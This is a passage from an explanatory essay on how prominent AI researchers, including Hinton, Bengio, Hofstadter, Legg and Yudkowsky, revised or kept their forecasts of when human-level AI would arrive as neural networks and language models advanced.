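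Geoffrey Hinton, whose deep belief networks had revived interest in neural networks in 2006, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and many other leading researchers had previously thought human-level AI was "decades or even centuries away", but now thought it could come "within a few years or decades".

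Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind deserve some weight because both men had helped to invent the methods that succeeded. But that experience did little to help them forecast. In 2006 they probably knew more than anyone else about what neural networks might do, and they still expected a long wait.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had written about minds and machines since the 1970s, believed that computers could in principle equal human intelligence. In a mid-2023 podcast interview, he said the goal had seemed "so far away, I wasn't worried about it". He described losing his belief that it was far off as "a very traumatic experience". He had also thought that a mind needed a much richer structure than a program trained to predict words, so the success of language models was evidence against his theory as well as his timeline.

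Legg is the exception, because he saw no reason to change his forecast. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he kept his prediction for human-level AGI at "a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". The mode is the single most likely year, and it has now passed. In autumn 2023 he still gave even odds of AGI by 2028, though far fewer people found that absurd by then. He had also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny that AGI had arrived when it did. That may be correct, but their denial would not show that AGI had arrived, since they would also deny it if it hadn't.

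By 2008 Yudkowsky had already given up his earliest dates, and he argued that real progress required understanding what one was trying to make. His later correction was about method. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was "a bit smarter than I thought this technology was going to scale to". Its developers had made it more capable largely by training a bigger network on more text, though they could not explain in detail how it produced its answers.
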